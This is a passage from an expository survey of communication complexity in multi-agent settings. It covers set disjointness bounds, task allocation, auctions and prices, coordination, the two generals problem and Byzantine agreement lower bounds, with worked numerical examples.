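*X*ᵢ is agent *i*'s input, *R*ᵢ its private random choices and Πᵢ the messages it sends and reads. The subscript −*i* stands for all the other agents together. The first term is what agent *i* learns about the other inputs. The second is what its messages would reveal about its own input to someone who held everything the other agents hold. The second term is large in the secret sum because that person could subtract the total agent *i* received from the total it sent. Rosén and Urrutia prove that a protocol must send at least MIC/8 − *k*² bits. For disjointness, MIC grows as *kn*, so the bound is useful when calendars are long compared with the number of agents.

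### Why the blackboard is cheaper

On a blackboard, one busy agent can rule out a slot for everybody with a single entry. In the simplest protocol, the agents take turns writing down their busy slots, skipping any already on the board. A slot number takes 12 bits, so the total for 4,000 slots is about 48,000 bits.

*The Communication Complexity of Number-In-Hand Set Disjointness with No Promise* (Braverman and Oshman, 2015) shortens the entries by having agents write slots in batches. If no slot suits everyone, each remaining slot has at least one busy agent, so at least one of the sixteen agents can rule out a sixteenth of the slots. The first agent who can do this writes that many slots as one batch, and agents who can't pass with a single bit. Naming 250 of 4,000 slots one at a time takes 3,000 bits, but naming them as a batch takes about 1,340, because their order doesn't matter. The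 agents then repeat the process with the remaining slots. If everyone passes, a common slot exists. Once fewer than *k*² = 256 slots remain, the agents list them individually. The total is about 23,000 bits.

Braverman and Oshman also prove that no protocol does better by more than a constant factor. To rule out a slot, the agents must identify on the board one of them who is busy then. On the hard inputs used in the proof, each agent is busy in a given slot with probability about 1/*k*, so identifying a busy one conveys about log *k* bits. Every agent must also be ready to write at least one bit, because a silent agent might be the only busy one. This adds the separate *k* term to the bound.

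*Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (Kazemi and Jog, 2026) gives a simpler proof of the *n* log *k* part. The proof compares a slot in which nobody is busy with one in which each agent is busy with probability 1/√*k*. About √*k* agents can tell these apart by writing down whether they are busy. Each of those bits carries about log₂(√*k*)/√*k* bits of information when agents are busy at that rate, so together they reveal an amount proportional to log *k*. Kazemi and Jog show that no blackboard protocol that tells the two cases apart can reveal much less.

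The blackboard loses its advantage if the agents all have to write at once instead of taking turns. Braverman and Oshman (2017) show in *A rounds vs. communication tradeoff for multi-party set disjointness* that with *R* rounds, the agents need at least about *nk*^(1/*R*)/*R*⁴ bits. With one round, this bound is *kn* bits.

The blackboard's advantage also depends on counting the bits agents write rather than the bits they read. If fifteen agents each read 23,000 bits that others wrote, they read 345,000 bits in total, whereas the point-to-point protocol delivers only 60,015. Language models use compute to read, so a team of them would use more compute with the blackboard on this task.

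Some tasks require a lot of communication even when agents share a blackboard. Konrad and colleagues study agents who each hold some of the links in a network with *n* points. They prove that answering nearly every standard question about the network takes a number of bits at least proportional to *n*, even when the links are assigned to agents at random.

### Cutting a network in two

In a real network, not every agent has a link to every other. A lower bound for two agents still applies, because we can split the network into two groups and treat each group as a single agent, as with the two parts of a chip.

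Suppose *k* agents each hold a string of *n* bits and want to check, without error, that all the strings are equal. *Multiparty equality in the local broadcast model* (2025) explains that at least *n* bits must cross every cut dividing the agents into two groups, so each agent must exchange at least *n* bits with the rest. Adding this up over all agents counts every bit twice, once for its sender and once for its recipient, so the total is at least *kn*/2. The obvious protocol, in which the agents pass one copy along, takes about (*k* − 1)*n* bits. Noga Alon, Klim Efremenko and Benny Sudakov found protocols that come close to *kn*/2 for long strings whenever the network contains a ring through all the agents. In such a network, sixteen agents can compare million-bit files using about 8 million bits instead of 15 million.

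The same argument gives a minimum number of rounds. Let *C* be the number of bits that two agents would need for the task, *t* the number of links across the cut, and *b* the number of bits that each link can carry in a round, counting both directions. Then the number of rounds *r* satisfies

$$r \ge \frac{C}{t\,b}$$

Suppose the sixteen agents with calendars work in two offices of eight, with three links between the offices that each carry 100 bits per round. At most 300 bits can cross in a round. A protocol that never errs needs to send 4,001 bits between the offices, so it takes at least 14 rounds. A randomised protocol needs about 1,900 bits, so it takes at least 7 rounds. Faster links within each office would not change either minimum.

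To get strong bounds, theorists design networks in which a lot of information sits on either side of a narrow cut. *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Distributed Distance Computations, Even in Sparse Networks* (Abboud, Censor-Hillel and Khoury, 2016) does this for the diameter, the largest distance between any two agents, measured in links. Some links in its network depend on Alice's string and others on Bob's, arranged so that anyone who knows the diameter can tell whether the strings are disjoint. The agents on each side are numbered, and each connects to a few helpers that represent the binary digits of its number. Only the helpers have links across the cut. With *k* agents, about log *k* links, each carrying about log *k* bits per round, must carry a total number of bits proportional to *k*, which takes at least about *k*/log² *k* rounds.

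This is surprising because the diameter of these networks is a small constant, so any one message can reach everyone in a few rounds. Finding the diameter is slow because too much information has to pass through the middle of the network. Even estimating it to within a factor slightly below 3/2 takes at least about *k*/log³ *k* rounds. Estimating it to within a factor of 3/2 takes only about √*k* rounds when the diameter is small, ignoring logarithmic factors.

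Some tasks that look unrelated to disjointness can be used to solve it. *Distributed Verification and Hardness of Distributed Approximation* (2010) shows that agents who can check whether a chosen set of links connects the whole network can also solve disjointness. But arguments that split the agents into two sides can't always show how much communication a task needs. *Beyond Alice and Bob* (2020) considers the task of finding the largest set of agents with no links between them. Each side can find the largest such set among its own agents without communicating with the other, and the larger of the two is at least half the maximum size. Comparing their sizes takes very few bits, so no two-sided argument can show that finding a set half the maximum size is hard.

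### Information in silence

All the bit counts for disjointness above assume that agents learn nothing from when messages are sent. Agents who share a clock can learn from the timing, as in the leader election that needed only one announcement.

Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob one of 4,096 slot numbers, which normally takes 12 bits. She can wait that many rounds and then send a single bit. She can also split the 12 binary digits into groups and do the same for each group's value, starting the next group as soon as she has sent the bit for the previous one.

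| Digits in each group | Bits sent | Rounds at most |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 |
| 6 | 2 | 128 |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 |

Impagliazzo and Williams, in *Communication Complexity With Synchronized Clocks*, show that this exchange rate is close to the best possible. If two agents with synchronized clocks can solve a task by sending *b* bits within *t* rounds, they can solve it without clocks in O(*b*(1 + log(*t*/*b*))) bits. This is because an agent without a clock can send each bit together with the time at which it would have sent it, and that time takes only a logarithmic number of digits. So if the number of rounds is at most some fixed power of the input length *n*, waiting saves at most a factor proportional to log *n*.

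In the extreme version, *k* agents can complete any task by sending *k* − 1 bits in total. Each agent except a leader treats its whole input as a number, waits that many rounds and then sends the leader one bit. For the sixteen calendars this takes 15 bits, but the wait could last 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ rounds, a number with 1,205 digits.

Pandurangan, Peleg and Scquizzato, in *Message Lower Bounds via Efficient Network Synchronization*, describe what happens between these extremes. They simulate a team that has a clock on a network that doesn't. One agent keeps a list of the next round in which each of the others plans to send something, jumps straight to the earliest of these rounds, and tells the agents concerned to go ahead. The simulation skips all the silent rounds, and each bit that the original team sent costs only O(log *r*) bits, where *r* is the number of rounds. If a task takes *C* bits without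 a clock, then a team with a clock and *r* rounds needs at least

$$C_r = \Omega\!\left(\frac{C}{1+\log r}\right)$$

Even a million rounds can therefore reduce the bits for the calendars by only about a factor of 20, up to a constant.

Unlimited waiting doesn't always reduce communication to a few bits either. Pandurangan and colleagues show that if *k* agents don't know their neighbours' identities in advance, finding, say, the median of numbers spread among them takes about *k* bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, however long they wait. With far fewer bits, a fixed share of the agents would stay silent whatever numbers they held, and the others could learn nothing about those numbers. Waiting doesn't save rounds either, so the minimum number of rounds from a cut argument still holds, apart from small changes in the constant.

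Silence is also ambiguous if agents can fail, because a silent agent may have crashed. *Silence* (2018) shows when silence still carries information. Roughly, if at most *f* agents can crash and *f* + 1 agents would each have reported a problem, then silence from all of them means there is no problem, since at least one of them is still working.

The order in which messages arrive can carry information even without a clock. In an example from Rosén and Urrutia, agent A wants to tell agent B one bit, but every message in the protocol is a 0. A contacts C before D if the bit is 0, and D before C if it is 1. C and D each forward the 0 to B, and A waits for an acknowledgement before contacting the second agent. B learns the bit from which message arrives first. To keep the order from conveying extra information, Rosén and Urrutia require each agent to decide in advance whose messages it will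 wait for.

### Three patterns of communication

Bit counts don't show which agents need to communicate with each other. Three communication patterns cover many common tasks, and researchers have since built a benchmark for teams of language models around them.

Aggregation along a tree uses the fewest messages. To add up sixteen numbers, the agents pair off, and one agent in each pair sends its number to the other, which adds the two. The eight agents now holding sums do the same, and after four rounds one agent has the total. This takes 15 messages, because every agent except the one with the total sends exactly one. Without a clock, any task whose answer depends on every input needs at least *k* − 1 messages among *k* agents, since an agent that never sends anything can't affect the answer another agent computes.

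Aggregation works well when agents can combine partial results into something short, as they can for sums, maximums, counts and parity. Computing the parity of *k* single bits takes Θ(*k*) bits of communication, whether the agents use direct links or a coordinator. Partial results are longer when agents compare calendars, because they must list every slot that is free for everyone so far. Fifteen messages are still enough, but each can be 4,000 bits long. Medians are harder to combine, because the medians of two groups don't determine the median of both together. Pandurangan and colleagues cite a proof by Greg Frederickson that deterministic protocols without a clock need a number of messages proportional to *k* log(2*m*/*k*) to find the median of *m* numbers, if messages have limited length.

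In other tasks, each agent needs a different answer that depends on only a few of the others, so agents need to exchange information with their neighbours. Rosén and Urrutia describe *k* agents arranged in a circle in an arbitrary order, where each agent knows who comes before and after it and needs the next agent's bit. Over direct links this takes *k* bits, because each agent sends its bit to the agent before it. Through a coordinator, the number of bits grows at least in proportion to *k* log *k*, because the coordinator doesn't know the order. On a blackboard it again takes *k* bits, because the agents can write their bits in order of identity number and each can read the one it needs.

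The all-to-all shuffle, in which every agent needs something from every other agent, requires the most communication. Sorting is the standard example. Suppose sixteen agents each hold 1,000 records in random order, and the first agent must end up with the lowest thousand, the second with the next thousand, and so on. On average, only one record in sixteen starts with the right agent, so about 15,000 must move. Sending them directly takes 16 × 15 = 240 messages, one for each ordered pair of agents.

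A hub could reduce this to 30 messages by collecting all the records and sending them back sorted, but sorting still requires the agents to move a lot of data. Pandurangan and colleagues prove that *k* agents, each holding *n* records, need at least about *kn*/(log *k* log *r*) bits to sort them in *r* rounds. Their proof uses sorting to solve disjointness. If every agent labels its calendar entries with their slot numbers, sorting groups the entries by slot, and the agents need only a few more bits to find out whether there is a slot when everyone is free.

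A hub also makes sorting slower. If each link carries one record per round, direct exchange takes a little over 60 rounds once the agents know which records go where. Sorting through a hub takes more than 900 rounds, because each agent has to send nearly all its records over a single link.

| Pattern | Messages among 16 agents | Typical task | What crosses between two groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
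| Aggregation along a tree | 15 | Sum | One number |
| Exchange with neighbours | 16 | Next agent's bit in a circle | Two bits |
| All-to-all shuffle | 240 | Sorting 16,000 records | About 8,000 records |

The last column assumes that the tree joins the groups by a single link and that each group is half of the circle. Two offices with a slow connection can therefore add up their figures or pass results around a circle almost as easily as a single office, but sorting their records together takes time proportional to the number of records.

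## Dividing tasks and resources among agents

Unlike sorting records, where each agent ends up with a different part of a single right answer, dividing up work may have many equally good solutions, and the agents only have to settle on one. Having this choice saves less communication than one might expect.

### Splitting up tasks

*The Communication Complexity of Distributed Task Allocation* (Drucker, Kuhn and Oshman) studies *k* agents with *n* tasks to do. Each agent knows which tasks it can do, and at least one agent can do each task. At the end, each agent lists the tasks it will take, and every task must be on exactly one list. These final lists don't count as communication, and no agent needs to know who takes the tasks it leaves.

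Two agents never need more than *n* bits to divide *n* tasks. Alice sends Bob one bit per task to say whether she can do it, then takes all the tasks she can do and leaves him the rest. Drucker and colleagues prove that no protocol beats this by more than a constant factor, even if the agents share random bits and accept some chance of error.

This doesn't follow from the bound for set disjointness. Since every task is on at least one agent's input list, Alice and Bob can tell whether their lists overlap by checking whether the two lengths add up to more than *n*. They can find a shared task in O(log² *n*) bits by repeating this check on smaller and smaller halves of the task set. The proof instead uses the fact that dividing the tasks identifies many shared tasks at once.

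In a slightly simplified version of the argument, there are 1,600 tasks. Both agents can do 100 of them, chosen at random, and each agent has another 750 that only it can do. Alice therefore has 850 tasks and can't tell which 100 are shared. Any of her tasks that she leaves to Bob must be shared, because he has to be able to do it. Exactly one agent leaves each shared task, so one of the two, say Alice, leaves at least 50. If she picked 50 of her tasks at random, the chance that all of them were shared would be about 1 in 2¹⁷⁴. But if a protocol used only *t* bits, she could guess the whole transcript correctly with probability 2⁻ᵗ and identify 50 shared tasks without hearing from Bob. So *t* must be at least about 170, and the same calculation for *n* tasks gives a bound proportional to *n*. The minimum for 1,600 tasks is therefore between about 170 and 1,600 bits.

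Larger teams can use a blackboard. If all *k* agents simultaneously claim every task they can do, they finish in one round but may write up to *kn* claims. If they take turns and skip tasks that someone has already claimed, they write only *n* claims, one per task, but may need *k* rounds. Drucker and colleagues combine the two approaches. In round *i*, each agent claims each of its remaining tasks with probability 2ⁱ/*k*, or with certainty once 2ⁱ/*k* reaches one. If several agents claim the same task, the lowest-numbered agent gets it.

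Suppose eight robots must visit four locations. All eight can reach location A, robots 2, 5, 6 and 7 can reach B, robots 3 and 4 can reach C, and only robot 8 can reach D. In the first round, each robot makes each possible claim with probability 1/4. Suppose robots 3 and 6 both claim A, which goes to robot 3, and robot 5 claims B. In the second round the probability is 1/2, and robot 4 claims C. In the third round the probability is 1, so robot 8 claims D. Each claim takes five bits, three for the robot and two for the location.

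| Protocol | Claims | Bits | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robots claim at once | 15 | 75 | 1 |
| Robots take turns | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Random claims, in this run | 5 | 25 | 3 |

The random protocol needs few claims because the average number of claims for an open task doubles every round. A task usually stays open while that average is far below one, and someone has almost certainly taken it by the time the average is well above one. A task therefore usually receives only a few claims in the round when it is taken. The protocol uses O(*n* log(*n* + *k*)) bits in total, which is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound, and takes O(log *k*) rounds.

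Braverman and colleagues proved, by using task allocation to solve disjointness, that agents communicating over private channels need a number of bits proportional to *kn* if *k* is at least proportional to log *n*. For 1,000 agents and 4,000 tasks, *kn* is 4 million. On a blackboard, 4,000 claims of 22 bits each take 88,000 bits, and the random protocol uses a small multiple of that.

In a bidding method from *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026), every active agent sends its neighbours one fixed-size record per round, so the number of messages grows with the number of rounds times the number of links.

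### Goods that are worth more together

In task allocation, whether an agent can do a task doesn't depend on what else it takes on. Allocation requires far more communication when the value of one item depends on which others an agent receives. For example, a radio licence may be worth more to a company that also holds the licence for the next region.

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) considers agents who want to divide *L* items so that the total value is as high as possible. Each agent knows only what each bundle of items is worth to itself. There are 2ᴸ − 1 non-empty bundles, over a million for 20 items, so an agent can't practically describe all its values. The agents could hope to find the best division by asking only about the bundles that matter.

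Nisan and Segal show that when two agents divide 20 items, any protocol that guarantees more than half of the highest possible total value needs at least 184,756 bits of communication in the worst case. To guarantee half, each agent only has to report how much all 20 items together are worth to it, and the agent that reports the higher value gets everything.

There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 items out of 20. In the hard cases, each agent values any bundle of fewer than 10 items at 0 and any bundle of more than 10 at 1. Each bundle of exactly 10 can be worth either 0 or 1, independently of the others. A division that gives each agent 10 items is worth 2 if both agents value their bundles at 1, and the agents have to find such a division if one exists.

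These cases yield a fooling set, which pairs each pattern Alice might have with the opposite pattern for Bob, so that he values a ten exactly when Alice doesn't value the other ten. Every division into tens is then worth exactly 1. There are 2¹⁸⁴⁷⁵⁶ such pairs. If two of them had the same transcript, the crossed pairs, which combine Alice's pattern from one with Bob's from the other, would have it too, and all four would end with the same division. In at least one crossed pair, some division is worth 2, so the protocol must choose one worth 2. That division is worth 0 in the other crossed pair, although the agents could get 1 there by giving everything to one of them. So every pair in the fooling set needs its own transcript.

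For 40 items the bound is about 16 gigabytes, which Nisan and Segal estimate would take 164 years of continuous typing. They also prove that the average amount of communication is exponential in the number of items for some probability distributions over the agents' values, but they don't claim that those distributions are realistic.

### Why the best allocation reveals prices

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices summarise knowledge that is too scattered to send to a central planner. Nisan and Segal proved a strong version of this idea. If a protocol always finds the best allocation, its transcript contains enough information to work out prices that support that allocation, even if no message mentions a price.

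Suppose Alice values a single item at 7 and Bob values it at 4, and the protocol gives it to Alice. The pairs of values consistent with the transcript form a rectangle, so any value Alice might still have can occur with any value Bob might still have. Giving the item to Alice must be right for every such pair, so her lowest possible value is at least as high as Bob's highest. Any number between the two is a price at which Alice would buy and Bob would not. If Alice had said "at least 5" and Bob "at most 5", that price would be 5.

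For bundles, let *Sᵢ* be the bundle that agent *i* receives. The price of any other bundle *S* for that agent is

$$p_i(S) = p_i(S_i) + \max_{v_i}\,\big[v_i(S) - v_i(S_i)\big]$$

where *vᵢ* ranges over all the valuations agent *i* could have, given the transcript. The formula adds the most that the agent could gain by switching from *Sᵢ* to *S*, so at these prices no agent would rather buy a different bundle. Nor could a seller earn more from another allocation. If its prices added up to more, there would be valuations consistent with the transcript for which that allocation was better, because the agents' largest gains can all occur together. The protocol would then have made a mistake.

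These prices can differ between agents, and the price of a bundle need not be the sum of the prices of its items. If two agents' valuations make every allocation equally good, the prices must match the valuations up to a constant. A protocol must therefore be able to reveal any list of bundle prices, which is as long as a full description of one agent's values. This requirement holds even when all agents follow the protocol. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extends the result to many other rules for group decisions. For these rules, the transcript must reveal a set of options for each agent that includes the chosen option as that agent's favourite.

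### Values that make allocation cheap

Allocation takes little communication if the agents know in advance that their values have a simple form. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, each agent can report one number for each of the *L* items. One price per item is also enough if the items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes an agent want less of another. Nisan and Segal give a protocol for this case in which the amount of communication is polynomial in the number of agents, the number of items and the number of digits of accuracy.

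Even when agents' valuations are submodular, meaning each additional item adds less value the more an agent already has, getting within 2.5% of the best total for 20 items takes at least 184,755 bits. But a simple protocol guarantees at least half the best total. The agents go through the items in order and give each one to whoever gains most from it, which requires communicating 40 numbers for two agents and 20 items.

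The difference between exact and approximate answers is largest when the items are identical. Finding an exact optimum requires communicating at least *L* numbers, but the number of bits needed to get within any fixed percentage of it grows only as log *L*.

Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, list the best possible guarantees when communication may grow only as a fixed power of the number of items and agents. The table converts these guarantees into shares of the highest possible total.

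| What the agents know about their values | Best guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shrinks as 1/√*L* |
| A bundle is never worth more than its parts sold separately | 50% |
| A bundle is worth its highest total on any of several price lists | 63% |
| Each additional item adds less value | Between 63% and 82% |

Qiu and colleagues also found that adding agents whose wishes are very easy to describe can make allocation harder. If some new agents each want one particular bundle and nothing else, the guarantee in the second row falls from a half to a third, and the one in the third row from 63% to a half. In their construction, the items form a grid. Each new agent wants a whole column, and each original agent wants certain sets of items in its own row. The best allocation gives the original agents a few columns that suit all of them and the new agents the rest. Finding those few columns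 takes an exponential number of bits.

All these shares assume honest agents. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a payment scheme, gives them an incentive to be honest but needs exponential communication. The best known deterministic protocols that provide this incentive with polynomial communication guarantee only a share that shrinks roughly as 1/√*L*, even when each additional item adds less value.

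### One broadcast for everyone

A helper who already knew the best allocation would still have to announce supporting prices to prove that it was the best. If the agents simply trust the helper, much less may be enough. Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination Complexity*, measure how much. A coordinator knows every agent's input and broadcasts one message σ. Agent *i* then chooses its action from that message and its own input *xᵢ*:

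$$a_i = \pi(x_i, \sigma(x_1, \dots, x_k))$$

The coordination complexity of a problem is the length of the longest message the best such protocol needs. Conversation wouldn't help, because the coordinator could work out the whole transcript in advance and publish it. The coordinator could also publish the solution itself, so the measure is interesting only when a message shorter than the solution works.

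The main example is matching *k* agents to *g* types of goods. Each type has a limited number of copies, and each agent can use one copy of any of several types. The aim is to serve as many agents as possible. With a million agents and 100 types, publishing the assignment takes about 7 million bits. Cummings and colleagues show that O(*g* log(*gk*)) bits are enough to serve nearly the maximum number of agents if each type has many copies. In this example that is about 2,700 bits, up to a constant factor. They also show that serving any fixed fraction of the maximum takes Ω(*g*) bits.

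If there is only one copy of each good, *g* is about as large as *k* and the broadcast can't be much shorter than the assignment. In the proof, each agent can use several goods that many others can also use and one that almost nobody else can, but it can't tell which one that is. The broadcast has to help every agent find that good, just as the message in INDEX has to work for a reader who might want any entry.

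The short message is a list of prices, one per type. Each agent takes the type whose value to it, minus the price, is highest. Ordinary prices fail because of ties. Suppose 100 agents can use either of two types equally well, and there are 60 copies of A and 40 of B. Any prices will either send every agent to the same type or leave them all indifferent between the two. If they are indifferent and all pick A, 40 of them get nothing.

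Cummings and colleagues break the ties by slightly penalising agents for putting all their weight on one type. Each agent chooses shares *x* of the types to maximise

$$\sum_j (v_j - p_j)\,x_j - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_j x_j^2$$

where *vⱼ* is the value of type *j*, *pⱼ* is its price, η is a small number and the shares add up to at most one. This has exactly one best answer. In the example, let both types have value 1 and let η be 0.1. If A is free and B costs 0.02, every agent's best shares are 60% A and 40% B. Each agent then picks a type at random in those proportions. On average about 4 of the 100 agents miss out, and with 10,000 agents and proportionally more copies, about 0.4% do.

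The measure counts only the broadcast, not the communication the coordinator needs to learn everyone's inputs. Nisan and Segal's bound shows that this communication can be very large in other allocation problems.

### How fast agents can learn an equilibrium

Agents often have no coordinator and learn how to act by watching one another. *Communication complexity as a lower bound for learning in games* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) uses communication complexity to bound how fast agents can learn this way. Two players each choose one of *n* actions in every round, and each knows only its own payoffs. The players look for a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither would gain by changing only its own action.

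The players learn about each other's payoffs only through the actions they see. They learn at most log₂ *n* bits about each player per round, or 2 log₂ *n* in total, so if finding an equilibrium takes *C* bits of communication, learning one takes at least *C*/(2 log₂ *n*) rounds. This holds for any learning rule, whether the players are selfish, cautious or fully cooperative.

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes a number of bits proportional to *n*². For each cell of the payoff table, each player can send one bit saying whether it would stay there, which takes 2*n*² bits. The lower bound uses games in which every cell gives 1 to one player and 0 to the other. Almost all of these have no equilibrium, because the player with 0 can switch to a cell that gives it 1. There are two ways to combine the row player's payoffs from one such game with the column player's payoffs from another,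 and at least one of them produces a cell that gives 1 to both players, which is an equilibrium. These games without an equilibrium therefore form a fooling set with nearly 2 to the power *n*² members.

If each player has *n* = 100 actions, the players need to exchange about 10,000 bits in the worst case. They see at most 13.3 bits per round, so they need at least about 750 rounds. If one player has a single best reply to each of the other's actions, that player can list those replies, and the number of bits needed falls to an amount proportional to *n* log *n*. By the same argument, the players then need at least about 40 rounds.

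Conitzer and Sandholm left open the case of mixed equilibria, in which players choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007) showed that the communication needed to reach either a pure or a mixed equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. Some simple search procedures come close to this bound, so better learning rules can't help much in the worst case.

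These bounds don't include the computation needed to find an equilibrium once the players know enough about the payoffs. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that learning rules with certain properties and easily computed steps can't reach a Nash equilibrium in every game unless complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same.

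## Reaching agreement when messages are lost or agents fail

Every bound so far assumes that messages arrive and that agents follow the protocol. When either assumption fails, agents may be unable to agree on even one yes-or-no decision, however much they communicate.

### Two generals

In the two generals paradox, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of a valley held by an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses, so neither general will attack unless he is certain the other will. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture as they cross the valley. Jim Gray, a database researcher, named the problem in 1978, three years after other computer scientists had published a version about gangsters.

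General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. B doesn't know that it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so B won't attack either. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack, by showing that the generals can always do without the last one. Suppose a protocol guarantees a joint attack once five messages have arrived. The sender of the fifth can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the recipient must also attack even if the fifth message is lost, so four messages are enough. The same argument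 removes the fourth message, then the third, until none are left. But without any messages, B has never heard of the plan and won't attack. A protocol that never leaves one general to attack alone therefore never lets either attack, even if every message arrives.

Halpern and Moses show that even without a fixed time, the generals can't guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

### Common knowledge

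Halpern and Moses trace the problem to what each general knows about the other's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If *E*φ means that everyone knows φ, and *E*²φ that everyone knows that everyone knows it, then

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

where *C*φ means that φ is common knowledge and ∧ means "and".

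In any correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge when it happens. A attacks only when B does too, so when A attacks, A knows that both are attacking. The same goes for B. A also knows that B knows this, B knows that A knows it, and so on without end. But each delivered message adds only one level of this knowledge. After the first message B knows the plan, and after the acknowledgement A knows that B knows it. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if any message may be lost, messages can't make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become so without them.

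Some tasks need only a few levels. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second. After Bob's first no, Alice knows she is muddy, because if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. She couldn't have reasoned this way before the announcement, because she didn't know that Bob knew there was any mud. With *k* muddy children, *k* levels are enough, whereas the generals need every level.

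Uncertainty about how long messages take can prevent common knowledge even if every message arrives. Suppose each message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender can't tell which. A must wait one second to be sure that B has the message. B doesn't know when A sent it, so B must wait another second to be sure that A is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, so the agents never reach common knowledge. They would reach it after one second if every message took exactly one second, or if they shared a clock and A included the sending time in the message.

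All practical systems have some uncertainty of this kind, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, agents in them can never gain common knowledge of anything new. Agents can often manage with weaker forms, such as everyone learning a fact within a second of each other and knowing that this is so. Common knowledge also matters, in a different way, when agents try to agree on probabilities.

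### What real systems accept instead

One option is to accept a small chance of failure. Suppose each messenger independently has an even chance of getting through. A sends ten messengers and attacks regardless, and B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is then 1 in 1,024.

This relies on losses being random. If an adversary decides which messages to lose, the generals can still limit the risk by making a random choice that the adversary can't see. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a protocol with *R* rounds in which the chance of disagreement is at most 1/*R*. General A picks a secret whole number between 1 and *R* and includes it in its messages. Each general keeps track of a level, roughly how many steps of "I know that you know" the messages have established. At the end, a general attacks if its level is at least as high as the secret number. The two levels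 never differ by more than one, so if they end at 7 and 6, the generals disagree only if the number is 7.

Varghese and Lynch also proved that if a protocol always leads to an attack when both generals are in favour and every message arrives, its risk is at least 1/(*R* + 1). *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) raised this lower bound to 1/*R*, so the protocol is the best possible. Against an adversary, a risk of one in 1,024 therefore takes 1,024 rounds, compared with ten messengers when the losses are random.

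Unlike the generals, databases can wait, so they usually give up the deadline instead. When a customer buys a connector, one database records the payment and another reserves the item, and either both changes must go through or neither. In Gray and Lamport (2004), *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, the databases must never reach opposite decisions, but they are only required to reach a decision if enough of the network works properly for long enough.

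The classic method is two-phase commit. A coordinator asks every database whether it is ready to make its change permanent, and tells them to go ahead once they have all replied yes. With *N* databases this takes 3*N* − 1 messages when nothing goes wrong, or eight for three databases. If the coordinator fails after every database has replied yes, the databases can't determine whether it decided to go ahead, so they must wait until someone repairs it.

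Gray and Lamport replace the single coordinator with 2*F* + 1 coordinators, of which any *F* may fail. Three coordinators can thus survive one failure, but this takes more messages. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one agent may fail, no deterministic method can guarantee both that agents reach a decision and that they never disagree.

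### Byzantine agreement

A crashed coordinator does nothing, but an agent with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including telling one agent yes and another no. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors.

In Byzantine agreement, *n* agents each start with a 0 or a 1, and at most *f* of them are faulty. A correct protocol has to meet three conditions:

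- Termination: every correct agent gives an answer.
- Agreement: no two correct agents give different answers.
- Validity: if all correct agents start with the same value, that value is their answer.

Without validity, the agents could always answer 0 and never communicate. In the closely related task of Byzantine broadcast, only one agent starts with a value. If that agent is correct, all other correct agents must answer with its value. Agents that can solve agreement can also solve broadcast with about *n* extra messages, because the broadcaster can send everyone its value before they run the agreement protocol.

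### Why agreement takes a quadratic number of messages

Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, proved that deterministic broadcast protocols need a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of faults, *f*. A 2019 post on the blog Decentralized Thoughts, *Byzantine agreement needs quadratic messages*, gives a simplified proof that correct agents must send more than (*f*/2)² messages in the worst case. For 20 faults, that is more than 100 messages. The proof works even if all messages take a known time to arrive.

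Suppose one of 100 agents must tell the others "go" or "stop", and up to 20 may be faulty. If the other 99 never received a message, each could answer only one of the two words, so at least half would not answer "go" or at least half would not answer "stop". Say at least half would not answer "go", and pick ten of these agents.

Now suppose the broadcaster is correct and says "go", and the ten are faulty. Each of the ten follows the protocol, except that it ignores the first ten messages from agents outside the group and exchanges no messages with the other nine. By validity, all the correct agents answer "go".

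Suppose one of the ten, Carol, gets at most ten messages from outside the group. She ignores them all, so she acts exactly like an agent that has received no messages.

The proof then makes Carol correct and the agents outside the group that sent her messages faulty instead. They follow the protocol except that they never send Carol anything. The other nine members of the group behave as before. There are at most 9 + 10 = 19 faulty agents, which is within the limit. Carol now hears nothing, so she sends the same messages as she did when she was ignoring the messages sent to her. No other agent can tell the difference, so the correct agents outside the group still answer "go". But Carol, who is correct, doesn't answer "go" when she hears nothing, so the protocol has failed.

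To rule this out, each of the ten must receive at least eleven messages from correct agents, for a total of at least 110. Dolev and Reischuk's original proof uses a group of eleven, which gives a bound of (1 + *f*/2)², or 121 messages.

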